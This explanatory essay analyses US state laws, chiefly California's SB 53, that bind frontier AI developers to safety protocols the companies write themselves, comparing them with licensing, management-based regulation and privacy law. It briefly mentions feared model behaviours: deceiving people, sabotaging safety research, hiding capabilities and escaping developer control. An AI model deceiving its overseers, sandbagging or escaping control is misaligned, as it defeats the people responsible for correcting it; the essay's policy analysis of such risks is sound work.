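# Pseudoregulation: Laws That Bind AI Companies to Safety Protocols They Write Themselves

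## Laws that require AI companies to follow their own safety protocols

Three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to publish a protocol for keeping those models from causing very large harms, and then to follow it. Each company decides what its protocol contains, and no public body has to approve it, but the state can seek a fine if the company doesn't follow it. "Pseudoregulation" is a pejorative term for this kind of law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has enacted a similar law.

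A dispute from February 2026 illustrates how such a law works. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sorts dangerous abilities into levels in its Preparedness Framework. An ability counts as "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. A model at that level must have "robust and effective safeguards" before OpenAI releases it, according to excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organization that tests AI models. On February 5, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was the company's first to reach "High" for cybersecurity.

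Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rule and therefore California's law. According to Fortune (February 10, 2026), the group complained that promised safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do seemed to be missing. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to the new model's safety report, where it had described narrower conditions for applying those safeguards.

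A few months earlier, this would have been an argument about OpenAI's reputation, but under SB 53 it is also a legal question. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the statute's text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). California contributed very little to the rule in dispute, though. SB 53 contains no level called "High" and no list of safeguards for models that are good at hacking. OpenAI wrote both, and if it had left those safeguards out of its framework, the Midas Project could not have alleged this breach.

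### Four jobs in a safety regime

In any safety regime, whether for bridges, medicines or AI, somebody writes the rules, somebody with authority accepts them as good enough, somebody checks whether people are following them, and somebody punishes those who don't. One agency can do all four jobs, or several bodies can divide them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act divide them in an unusual way.

Both statutes list ten topics that the company must address in the document, such as how it decides that a model has become dangerous and how it protects the model from theft, but the company decides what to say about each one. It can also revise the document at any time without anyone's consent, though it must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days of a material change.

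Neither state gives an office the power to approve a company's safety protocol. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally, but it can't send back a weak protocol. New York comes closer to requiring a license. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file at a new office in the Department of Financial Services. For this statement, the statute lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. None of these items concerns safety, though the office may ask for more information.

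A company also breaks the law if it fails to publish a "compliant document," so California's attorney general could presumably sue over a protocol that skipped a required topic. It would be much harder to sue over one that covered every topic but made only weak commitments.

Compliance is hard to check because neither law provides for inspectors. The company itself gives the first account of whether it followed its protocol. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments, their results, the role of any outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfill the protocol. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. California also protects employees who work on these risks if they go to the attorney general. Beyond that, checking depends on outsiders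 who read the documents closely and complain, as the Midas Project did.

Often the company also decides whether its own rule applies. In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity while noting that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. That was the cautious choice, but it was OpenAI's to make, and a less cautious company could have decided against the "High" designation on the same evidence.

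Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states.

Only the attorney general can bring a case under California's law. New York's RAISE Act also gives private citizens no right to sue under it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

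Apart from the duties to publish, to report and not to mislead, the state can therefore punish a company only for breaking promises that the company chose to make. A precise promise exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague one, so these laws give companies an incentive to be vague. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company now designates as its protocol under SB 53, has some very precise passages and some very vague ones. Under it, OpenAI will not release a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels." OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and its finding that a model has or hasn't crossed a danger threshold "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence." This approach can be defended as honest, given how immature the science of testing AI models is, but it would be hard to prove in court that a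 company had failed to exercise its own holistic judgment.

OpenAI published that framework in May 2026, three months after the quarrel over GPT-5.3-Codex. The older Preparedness Framework remains in use. In its announcement of the new framework (OpenAI 2026), the company describes the older one as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. So OpenAI seems to have chosen which of its two documents the law requires it to follow, as well as what that document says.

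### Frontier models, safety protocols and catastrophic risk

Three terms determine who owes these duties and what they cover. The definitions below come from SB 53, and the final RAISE Act uses nearly identical ones.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to do that many. The definition measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do, so it is only a proxy for danger. Its advantage is that a company can work out in advance whether the law will cover it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year and must consider, among other things, whether companies can tell early on if they will be covered.

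Only a *large frontier developer* must write a protocol. This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller companies with a frontier model must still publish a basic report on it and report serious incidents.

A *safety protocol* is a company's written account of how it will assess and reduce severe risks. SB 1047, the failed California bill that came before SB 53, used the term "safety and security protocol." SB 53 uses "frontier AI framework," and companies have their own titles. Most of these documents center on a conditional promise. The company picks a threat, such as biological weapons, and describes an ability that would make the threat materially worse. OpenAI, for example, has a tier for models that give someone with only basic technical training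 meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The company then tests its models for that ability, names the safeguards required for a model that has it, and states what will happen if the safeguards aren't ready in time.

Of the twelve published policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine set capability thresholds, and a slightly different group of nine gave conditions under which the company would halt a release. Such variation is to be expected when each company writes its own rules. SB 53 narrows it slightly by requiring large developers to address thresholds, among other topics.

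*Catastrophic risk* has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. The risk has to be foreseeable and material, and it has to concern a single incident, with a frontier model as a material contributor, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
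- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The statute requires both the casualty figure and one of the three kinds of conduct, though Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an otherwise useful summary, lists them as alternatives. A chatbot that gave ruinous tax advice to a million people would not qualify, however large the total loss. A cyberattack in which a human hacker directs the model at every step apparently would not qualify either, since the second kind of conduct requires the absence of human oversight. OpenAI's cybersecurity tiers do cover help to human attackers, so a company's protocol can cover dangers outside the statute's definition.

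### From voluntary policies to law

Before any law required it, several companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023, and at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen agreed to do so, according to METR. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later; it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted its law on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its protocol and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

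California's legislature openly built SB 53 on what AI companies already did. The bill's opening findings describe published safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but state that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently. While the bill was pending, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described it as requiring a handful of powerful companies to publish what most of them already shared and to follow their own policies.

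Under SB 1047, too, developers would have designed the details of their own protocols, a feature that Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) praised for "allowing for agile, technically informed compliance." But the bill would also have imposed a general duty of reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and required developers to pay for yearly outside audits. SB 53 kept the self-written protocol and dropped both of these requirements.

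### The word "pseudoregulation"

The word "pseudoregulation" has no established use in writing on AI. Professionals who describe these laws use milder terms. An analysis prepared for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch," and law firms mostly write about transparency and disclosure. Critics tend to describe the arrangement without naming it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher objects to a system that lets companies write the safety rules and grade their own compliance. Gallagher is criticizing voluntary commitments, so the objection applies here only to the extent that the new laws have left that system in place.

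Outside AI, people occasionally use related words as insults. One British critic of alternative medicine, for instance, has called a body that registers complementary therapists a "pseudo-regulator." That accusation concerns a regulator that exists but doesn't do its job, whereas under SB 53 nobody has the job of judging the protocol.

The term "pseudoregulation" implies that a law looks like regulation, with duties, fines and an attorney general, but doesn't actually regulate. Somebody who uses it could be making either of two complaints. The first is that a company that sets its own safety standard is bound to nothing it wouldn't have chosen anyway. The second is that even a good promise does little if outsiders can't tell whether the company kept it. Illinois's audits may do a lot for enforcement, but they don't address the first complaint, because an auditor who compares a company's conduct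 with the company's own document has no say over whether the document is any good.

The Future of Privacy Forum reports that some critics of SB 53 have the opposite complaint, that its requirements are unduly burdensome for developers. A law can be both a burden and a sham if it produces a lot of paperwork and changes no decisions. The fairest test of the name "pseudoregulation" is probably whether these laws change what companies do. The name is accurate if companies can comply without ever delaying a release or adding a safeguard they would otherwise have skipped. But if the threat of a fine makes a company keep a promise it would have preferred to drop, the law is regulating that company, even though the company wrote the rule.

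## How this model differs from licensing, technical standards and disclosure rules

Four questions are enough to classify most safety laws: who writes the safety rule, who approves it, who checks whether companies follow it, and what counts as a breach. The last answer depends heavily on the others, since a regulator can punish a company only for breaking an existing rule.

An invented case helps to compare the answers. A company has trained a frontier model that can give someone with basic laboratory training real help in making a known biological weapon. Its engineers have built a filter that blocks such answers. The company releases the model but leaves the filter off for business customers, some of whom had complained that it interfered with legitimate research. Nobody has been hurt so far. Whether a regulator could punish the company depends on which of these regimes applies:

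| Regime | Who writes the safety rule | Who approves it | Who checks compliance | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The state sets conditions; the company describes its product | A public body, in advance | The licensing body | Acting without a license or departing from its terms |
| Prescriptive technical standard | The state | The state, by adopting it | Government inspectors | Not using the required method |
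| Performance standard | The state sets the result; the company picks the method | The state, by adopting it | Government, by measuring results | Missing the required result |
| Management-based regulation | The company, within the state's criteria | Sometimes a public body | Inspectors or auditors, to varying degrees | An inadequate plan and, usually, not following the plan |
| Enforced self-regulation | The company | A public body, in advance | The company's compliance staff, under government supervision | Breaking the approved rules |
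| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The company, on topics the state lists | Nobody | The company reports on itself; employees and outsiders can complain | Breaking its own protocol, not publishing a required document, or misleading the public |
| Privacy promises under federal deception law | The company, if it wants to | Nobody | The Federal Trade Commission | A broken promise that is likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them |
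| Pure disclosure law | Nobody; the state only lists what to publish | Nobody | The enforcing agency and readers | Not publishing, or publishing falsehoods |
| Voluntary commitment | The company | Nobody | The company and outsiders | Nothing, under safety law |

### Licenses, technical standards and performance standards

Under a licensing law, a company must wait for a public body's approval. Nuclear power is the usual comparison, and Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* contrasts SB 53 with that tradition of inspections, verification and institutional monitoring.

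A license can also turn the applicant's description of its own product into a binding rule. The criminologist Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, describes a case in which Chrysler applied for the federal certificate it needed to sell its vehicles. The application listed specifications that might affect the vehicles' emissions, and the government penalized Chrysler for violating some of them. Chrysler objected that its cars still met the federal emission limits, but an appeals court upheld the penalties.

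A licensing body could treat the company with the filter in the same way. Releasing the model without a license would be the breach. If the company's application had described a filter for all users, leaving it off for some would depart from the license, and the regulator wouldn't have to show that anyone had received dangerous help. The drawback of such a system is delay. Braithwaite cites figures from 1973, when the Atomic Energy Commission took an average of six months to approve a nuclear plant's construction permit if only the applicant took part, and 29 months if an outside party intervened with full standing.

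Other laws let companies act without prior approval but set rules for how they act. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts these rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the state intervenes. Technology-based rules govern what the firm does by requiring a particular device or procedure. Performance-based rules govern the results. Management-based rules govern the planning the firm does before it acts.

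A technology-based law might require a particular type of filter on every frontier model. The regulator would then have an easy case against the company, which didn't use the filter for its business customers. But it could do little about a competitor that installed the required filter when users had long known how to get around it. Coglianese and Lazer add that such rules can remove a firm's incentive to look for something better. Executives at some leading drug companies told Braithwaite that federal rules on manufacturing and laboratory practice had at times forced them to adopt second-best controls.

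A performance standard avoids that problem by leaving the method open. The state could require, for instance, that a model give useful answers to no more than one in ten thousand dangerous requests in an official test. The company could meet the limit with a filter or by keeping the relevant biology out of the training data. The regulator would test the version that business customers use and punish the company if the model failed.

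This works only if the government can measure what it cares about. Coglianese and Lazer point out that nobody had devised a simple laboratory test for the safe handling of chemicals, and that chemical accidents are rare. Biological attacks with AI help pose the same problem, but worse. A regulator can't wait to count them, so it would have to rely on tests of what a model might help someone do, and a dangerous model could pass a poor test.

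### Management-based regulation

Coglianese and Lazer use the term management-based regulation for rules that require firms to "engage in their own planning and internal rule-making efforts" toward a public goal. They expect it to be most useful where results are hard to measure and where no single safeguard suits every firm, because firms differ or their technology keeps changing. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. There are few large developers, but their methods change within months. This is probably the best theoretical argument for letting them write their own protocols.

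American food safety rules show how such a law works when it has some force. Under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, a meat processor lists what could contaminate the food at each step of production. It identifies the points where it can remove or reduce each hazard and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It also writes down how it will monitor the limits and what it will do if one isn't met. The processor chooses both the limits and the technology.

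The processor doesn't need permission to start using its plan. But inspectors from the Department of Agriculture can read the plan and the records, take samples and observe the work. They can later find the processor in violation if the plan doesn't meet the department's requirements. Shipping contaminated food is also a violation.

A law of this type would require the AI company to treat biological weapons as a hazard and to say where it blocks dangerous help. The regulator could punish the company for failing to provide a filter for everyone if its plan promised one, or for writing a plan that exempted business customers without a good reason.

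Coglianese and Lazer also ask what the law should make compulsory: planning, carrying out the plan, or both. In their model, planning costs the firm *C*. Carrying out the plan then brings the firm a net payoff *M*, which can be negative. The firm learns *M* only by planning, so beforehand it has to go by the expected value, E(*M*). There are four possible cases:

- If E(*M*) is greater than *C* and *M* turns out to be positive, the firm plans and follows through without any law.
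- If E(*M*) is less than *C* but *M* would be positive, the state only has to compel planning, because a firm that has made the plan will want to use it.
- If E(*M*) is greater than *C* but *M* turns out to be negative, the firm plans willingly and the state has to compel it to follow through.
- If E(*M*) is less than *C* and *M* is negative, the state has to compel both.

Massachusetts relied on the second case in a law that requires firms to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to carry out the plans. Coglianese and Lazer think the fourth case is the most common. As written, SB 53 is designed for the fourth case, since a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its protocol.

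Compelling firms to follow through on their plans can discourage them from planning at all. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that planning will uncover a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. But if there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that helps only the public, and the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million on it, the expected gain becomes an expected loss of $100,000, and the firm would rather not plan.

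SB 53 requires the AI companies it covers to write a protocol, but they can write one that commits them to little. Coglianese and Lazer predict roughly this, arguing that if the regulator can't evaluate the planning, firms will tend to write plans that minimize their own costs and then carry out those plans.

One remedy is for the regulator to approve plans in advance, but Coglianese and Lazer treat this as optional. The regulator can also keep plans on file without approving them, or look at them only during an inspection or after an accident. Canada approves fish processors' safety plans in advance. The United States doesn't, which Coglianese and Lazer attribute to the American agency's lack of resources relative to the number of plants. That reason is weaker for frontier AI, because METR found only twelve published safety policies to compare in 2025. A state would have few plans to review,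 although it would need people who could judge them.

### Enforced self-regulation

Under Braithwaite's 1982 proposal, each company must write rules that fit its own circumstances and have them approved by a public agency. The agency sends back rules that are too lax, and citizens' groups can comment during its review. It may not approve rules that fall below minimum standards set by the legislature. Breaking these "privately written and publicly ratified rules" after approval is punishable by law. Ayres and Braithwaite included a revised version of the article in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

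As in Braithwaite's system, SB 53 has companies write their own rules and the state punish violations, but it doesn't require the government to ratify the rules. It also leaves out part of his system for checking compliance. Under his proposal, each company would have its own inspectors, whom government inspectors would audit for independence and toughness. If management overruled the company's inspectors, its compliance director would have to tell the agency or face criminal liability. SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general about a danger, but it doesn't require them to.

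Under Braithwaite's system, the agency would have read the AI company's protocol before it took effect, and could have sent it back if it exempted business customers from the filter. If the company had promised a filter for everyone and then switched it off for some, it would have broken an approved rule. If its compliance staff had objected, they would have told the agency.

The missing approval also weakens one of Braithwaite's main arguments for letting companies write rules, which was that it would make convictions easier. His example was the requirement in many countries that companies present "true and fair" accounts. Prosecutors struggled with that phrase because a company could always find an eminent accountant to defend what it had done. He thought a violation would be much easier to prove if each company had to write precise accounting rules for itself.

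A company that expects to be prosecuted for breaking its own rules has a strong incentive to keep them as vague as "true and fair." Braithwaite's scheme lets the agency refuse such wording, but nobody can refuse it under SB 53, so phrases such as OpenAI's "holistic judgment" can end up in a legally binding document.

Braithwaite didn't consider his idea entirely new. American coal mines already had to submit roof-support plans to a federal agency for approval. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to sixty days in prison for not following the approved plan. It was the only case Braithwaite knew of in which an executive had gone to prison for breaking rules that a company had written and the state had approved.

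### Disclosure laws and voluntary commitments

Under a pure disclosure law, the state decides what a company must publish but sets no safety rule. The company breaks the law by staying silent or lying. California has such a law for AI training data, which, according to CalMatters, requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about the data they used. A similar law on biological risks might require the company to reveal that its business customers have unfiltered access, but it would let the company continue providing that access.

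SB 53 itself treats smaller frontier developers much this way. When they release a model, they must publish basic facts such as its release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, according to the text in AGORA. They must also report serious incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These rules would not stop a small company from releasing the model in the example without a filter.

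Some critics would classify SB 53's duties for large developers as disclosure rules. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions."

That description leaves out the duty to comply. Suppose a large developer's protocol promises the filter for all customers, but the company switches it off for some of them and truthfully announces this the same day. The company has met any duty to disclose, but it has broken its own protocol, and under SB 53 disclosing the breach is no defense. It could have avoided the breach by changing the protocol first, so the duty is weaker than it looks, but it does require more than honesty. The same analysis's other objection, that SB 53 lacks verified compliance, is harder to answer.

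If the promise had appeared only in a voluntary policy, breaking it wouldn't have breached any safety law. Such policies have been common since 2023, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that most of them cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, along with hacking and autonomous behavior. They differ in how often the company tests its models, how much margin it leaves below a danger threshold, and whether the last resort is to pause development or to delete the model. These differences could now affect what California can punish each company for, if the company carries its promises over into its SB 53 protocol.

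### Privacy policies

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may still be guilty of deceiving people. American privacy law, which grew largely out of this idea, is the area of law most similar to SB 53.

In the late 1990s, few American laws limited what websites could do with personal data. Companies began to post privacy policies, partly to persuade politicians that more laws were unnecessary. Only 2% of websites had a privacy notice in 1998, but by 2001 virtually all of the most popular ones did (Solove and Hartzog 2014). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, at first let companies write the rules and enforced them itself.

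The FTC's main legal tool was a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To show deception, the FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does or buys. Private lawsuits achieved much less. Passengers who sued airlines for sharing their records with the government after the September 11 attacks lost, mainly because they couldn't prove damages.

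In 2002 the FTC brought a case against the drug maker Eli Lilly, which had unintentionally disclosed personal information about users of its Prozac website in an email to 669 people. The FTC alleged that Lilly hadn't trained its staff properly, hadn't supervised the inexperienced employee who sent the message and hadn't tested the program beforehand. The FTC usually faults a company for not taking the precautions it had promised. Solove and Hartzog note that it doesn't seem to treat every leak as a broken promise. The duty to comply with a protocol under SB 53 works similarly, because a breach depends on whether the company followed its protocol, not on whether a disaster occurred.

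The FTC would have trouble proving deception over the biological weapons filter. The business customers knew they had unfiltered access, since some had asked for it, so the company hardly misled them. Other customers may have believed a public promise that the filter covered everyone, but the FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to affect their decisions. Most of the people a biological weapon might kill aren't customers. SB 53 removes these obstacles, because California's attorney general only has to show that the company didn't comply with its protocol.

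SB 53 also closes a larger gap by requiring large developers in California to cover dangerous capabilities and safeguards in their protocols, though they can still say very little about them. Solove and Hartzog observe that the FTC seemed to have nothing to enforce if a company had no privacy policy and no special statute covered it. An AI company that never mentioned biological weapons would likewise have been safe from a charge of breaking its word.

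The FTC's powers go further than those SB 53 creates in one respect. The agency can also act against "unfair" practices, even if a company has made no promise. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has treated some retroactive changes to privacy policies as unfair, for example. Of the 154 privacy complaints that Solove and Hartzog analyzed, 87 clearly relied on deception and 46 on unfairness. SB 53 has no similar general ban that applies regardless of what a company's protocol says.

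California's own privacy law is an even closer match in structure. Since the early 2000s, the state has required commercial websites that collect personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy (Justia, *2023 California Code*, 2023). The policy must state, among other things, whether other parties may track the site's visitors across different websites (FindLaw, *California Code, Business and Professions Code*), and a site can comply by stating that they may.

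A site also breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own policy, either "knowingly and willfully" or "negligently and materially," according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22576*. California therefore required sites to have a policy covering listed topics, and penalized them for breaking it, about two decades before SB 53, which the legislature placed in the same division of the code.

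SB 53 is worded more strictly. Its penalty clause covers any failure by a large developer to comply with its own framework and doesn't mention intent, negligence or materiality. The seriousness of the violation affects only the size of the fine. Even so, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

### Is this management-based regulation with weak inspection?

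A skeptic could say that SB 53 is ordinary management-based regulation without inspectors, rather than a new kind of law.

Coglianese and Lazer's definition supports the skeptic. They don't require that a regulator approve a firm's plan, and they say their category resembles what Braithwaite called enforced self-regulation. They even include the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, which lets firms ignore their own plans and keep them secret. SB 53 is stricter on both points.

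There is also an old precedent for punishing a company for breaking a plan that no agency has approved. Braithwaite describes federal rules, as they stood in 1982, that required companies handling oil to write spill-prevention plans. A company could owe $5,000 a day for not following its plan, although the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the plan only if a spill occurred. Braithwaite remarked that in this respect the agency had gone further than his own proposal.

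Inspection is only part of the difference. Suppose California hired two hundred inspectors and gave them access to every large developer's records. They would soon discover that business customers were using the model without the filter. The state would have a strong case if the developer's protocol committed it to a filter for everyone, but the inspectors could do very little if the developer had promised one "where appropriate" or exempted business customers. A meat inspector with the same access, by contrast, could cite the processor for having a bad plan.

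It matters more whether anyone outside the company can judge the plan by a standard the company didn't write. The food rules give that power to a government department. In Massachusetts, a state-authorized planner has to certify that each plan meets the state's criteria. For the oil spill plans, a professional engineer had to attest that the plan followed good engineering practice. *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, by Coglianese and Nash, includes such oversight in its description of management-based regulation. It calls the government a "meta-regulator," which directs firms to regulate themselves but keeps the power to oversee whether their internal management is adequate. California has kept almost none of that power, so SB 53 fits Coglianese and Lazer's broad definition but not Coglianese and Nash's narrower one.

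A company probably couldn't comply with SB 53 by publishing a document that promises to do nothing about catastrophic risks. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks," and a court could well decide that such a document doesn't meet this definition. The company would then have failed to publish a compliant framework. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, therefore probably goes too far when it argues that nothing in the law prevents a company from declaring, in effect, that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. However, a protocol with a weak filter and a long list of exemptions would probably pass.

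Requiring the protocol to be *reasonable* might be enough to change the law's classification, because a court could then ask whether it was reasonable to exempt business customers from the filter. According to ARI, the RAISE Act required reasonable safety protocols when New York's legislature first passed it. The final version, which the governor negotiated afterward, lets the company decide what to say on each topic, as California's law does.

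New York may still end up closer to ordinary management-based regulation. Its new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If the office can set criteria for what a protocol must achieve, and does so, New York would have its own standard for judging whether a protocol is adequate. If the office can regulate only how companies file their documents and what information they send, the RAISE Act will stay in the same row of the table as SB 53.

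## When letting companies write the rules works: arguments and the record of other industries

A legislator who wants to regulate frontier AI can copy SB 53 or pass a stricter law, such as one with a safety floor, a minimum level of safety that applies whatever a company's protocol contains. Governments have faced similar choices in other industries for decades, and have let companies write their own plans for reducing pollution, keeping meat clean and preventing disasters on oil rigs. Some of these programs seem to have worked, though it isn't always clear that the plans were the reason.

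### Arguments for flexibility

The most familiar argument is that companies know their operations better than any regulator could. Coglianese and Lazer cite the fruit juice industry, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed that no two processors shared a source of ingredients, a technique or an identical plant. A juice maker knows which of its machines tend to fail, but an annual inspector probably doesn't. AI developers similarly know what data went into a model, how it behaved during training and which safeguards their staff want to turn off.

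The same knowledge makes it easier for a company to hide hazards. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to spot on their own, particularly if it would be expensive to fix. So a company can most easily leave out the hazards for which its expertise is most valuable.

AI developers' knowledge also has limits. Brookings, while defending SB 1047 in 2024, conceded that it is quite difficult to find out everything a frontier model can do. Developers are less sure of both the hazard and the remedy than a meat processor, who knows that Salmonella is dangerous and that cooking kills it. They still know more than the state does, but that is a weaker reason to let them write the rules than it is for meat processors.

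Detailed technical rules can also become obsolete, according to *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* (2018), part of a study of high-hazard industries by the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body. Even a rule that refers to an industry standard can fall behind, because an American agency usually has to amend the rule before it can require a newer version. A statute that named particular tests for AI models would go out of date even faster.

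Under SB 53, a company can update its protocol as soon as it learns something new. It can weaken the protocol just as quickly, as ARI complains. The parts of the law that the legislature wrote, such as the definition of a frontier model, change only when the legislature amends them. ARI thinks California can cope with this because its legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. Congress might take years to make similar changes, so ARI wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which models, developers and incidents the law covers.

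Another argument is that one rule can't fit every company. This was clearly true in chemical safety, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 1992 rule covered more than 25,000 facilities, from drug factories to wastewater plants. It is less obviously true of frontier AI, where a regulator could conceivably write separate requirements for each of the few large developers. A better reason for flexibility is that these developers' methods change quickly.

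Some companies don't want flexibility. According to the National Academies, large pipeline operators tended to prefer writing their own safety programs. But when the federal pipeline regulator began requiring such programs from local gas distributors too, many of the smaller utilities complained that they didn't have the engineers to write them, and they preferred direct instructions. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because smaller companies don't have to write a protocol.

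Coglianese and Lazer mention a psychological advantage: managers are more likely to find a rule reasonable, and so to follow it, if their own company wrote it. This seems plausible for rules that require little sacrifice, but less certain for a promise to hold back a finished model while a competitor releases one.

Supporters of SB 53 also hope that publication will spread good practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed the bill. According to *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025), the company said the bill would formalize what it and other developers already did, and that without such requirements companies might have incentives to put growth ahead of safety and transparency. Once protocols are public and binding, a cautious company at least knows its competitors have to publish something too.

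Experience in other industries suggests that good practice spreads slowly. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, describe a voluntary federal program for metal finishers that began in 1998. The program helped spread information about preventing pollution, but only a small percentage of shops joined, and many of the improvements that members reported came before it started. The pipeline regulator expected operators to develop expertise in modeling risks that would then spread through the industry. This took longer than it had hoped, so it had to build its own expertise, and it worked with small operators to develop a computer program that helps them write their plans.

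### Arguments for a stricter law

The obvious objection to letting companies write their own rules is that the company with the most to gain from a lax standard sets it. The usual reply is that companies have their own reasons to be safe. An airline whose planes kept crashing would soon lose passengers, and an AI company whose model helped someone kill thousands of people might not survive the scandal.

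But the harm a company does to the public can exceed everything the company has to lose. The National Academies note that after a catastrophe some firms may be unable to compensate the victims in full. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore accept more risk than the public would want. It may also escape blame. Coglianese and Lazer observe that food companies underinvest in safety partly because contamination is hard to trace to a particular plant. Tracing a biological attack to help from a particular model could be at least as hard.

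Competitors might also settle on a low standard. Coglianese and Nash summarize a Harvard workshop on environmental management at which one participant argued that trade associations tend to write codes around the lowest common denominator. SB 53 doesn't require companies to agree on a common text, so a careful company can promise more than its rivals. But companies can also read how little their rivals have promised, so publication can spread low standards as well as good ones. The threat of a fine gives every company another reason to promise less.

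A plan may also satisfy the law on paper but change nothing. According to the National Academies, people in the offshore oil industry call it "pencil-whipping" when a company documents its management system extensively while its workers carry on much as before.

Research on paper mills offers one reason to expect this. Robert Kagan and colleagues, whose work Coglianese and Nash describe, studied mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They classified managers from "true believers," who went well beyond the law, to "environmental laggards," who resisted even their basic legal duties. The mills with more committed managers polluted less. If commitment rather than paperwork reduced the pollution, then a law that forces laggards to write plans won't make them believers. Coglianese and Nash consider this an open question, since a formal system may also help well-meaning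 managers who wouldn't otherwise know where to start.

ARI, an AI safety group, calls SB 53 a good first step but argues that a federal version would need four things the law lacks: a way to verify compliance, a standard for judging whether commitments are good enough, a way to keep the law current, and a power to respond to emergencies. The last gets less attention than the others. If a company discovered that a model already in use posed a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 would require it to reduce the risk only if its own protocol committed it to doing so.

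ARI also quotes the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The report warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and cited the tobacco industry as an example of companies that distorted public understanding despite the evidence. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, helped lead the report, so a person can oppose that bill and still doubt that publishing documents is enough. Newsom said of SB 53 that it "does a little, not enough."

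Supporters of SB 1047 could partly answer the objection that companies would set their own standard, because the bill also required them to take reasonable care. Brookings argued that this added little burden, since ordinary negligence law already imposed the same duty on AI developers. If that is right, SB 53 leaves that duty in place for people who can show that a company's carelessness injured them. But SB 53 doesn't give the state a way to enforce the duty before anyone is hurt.

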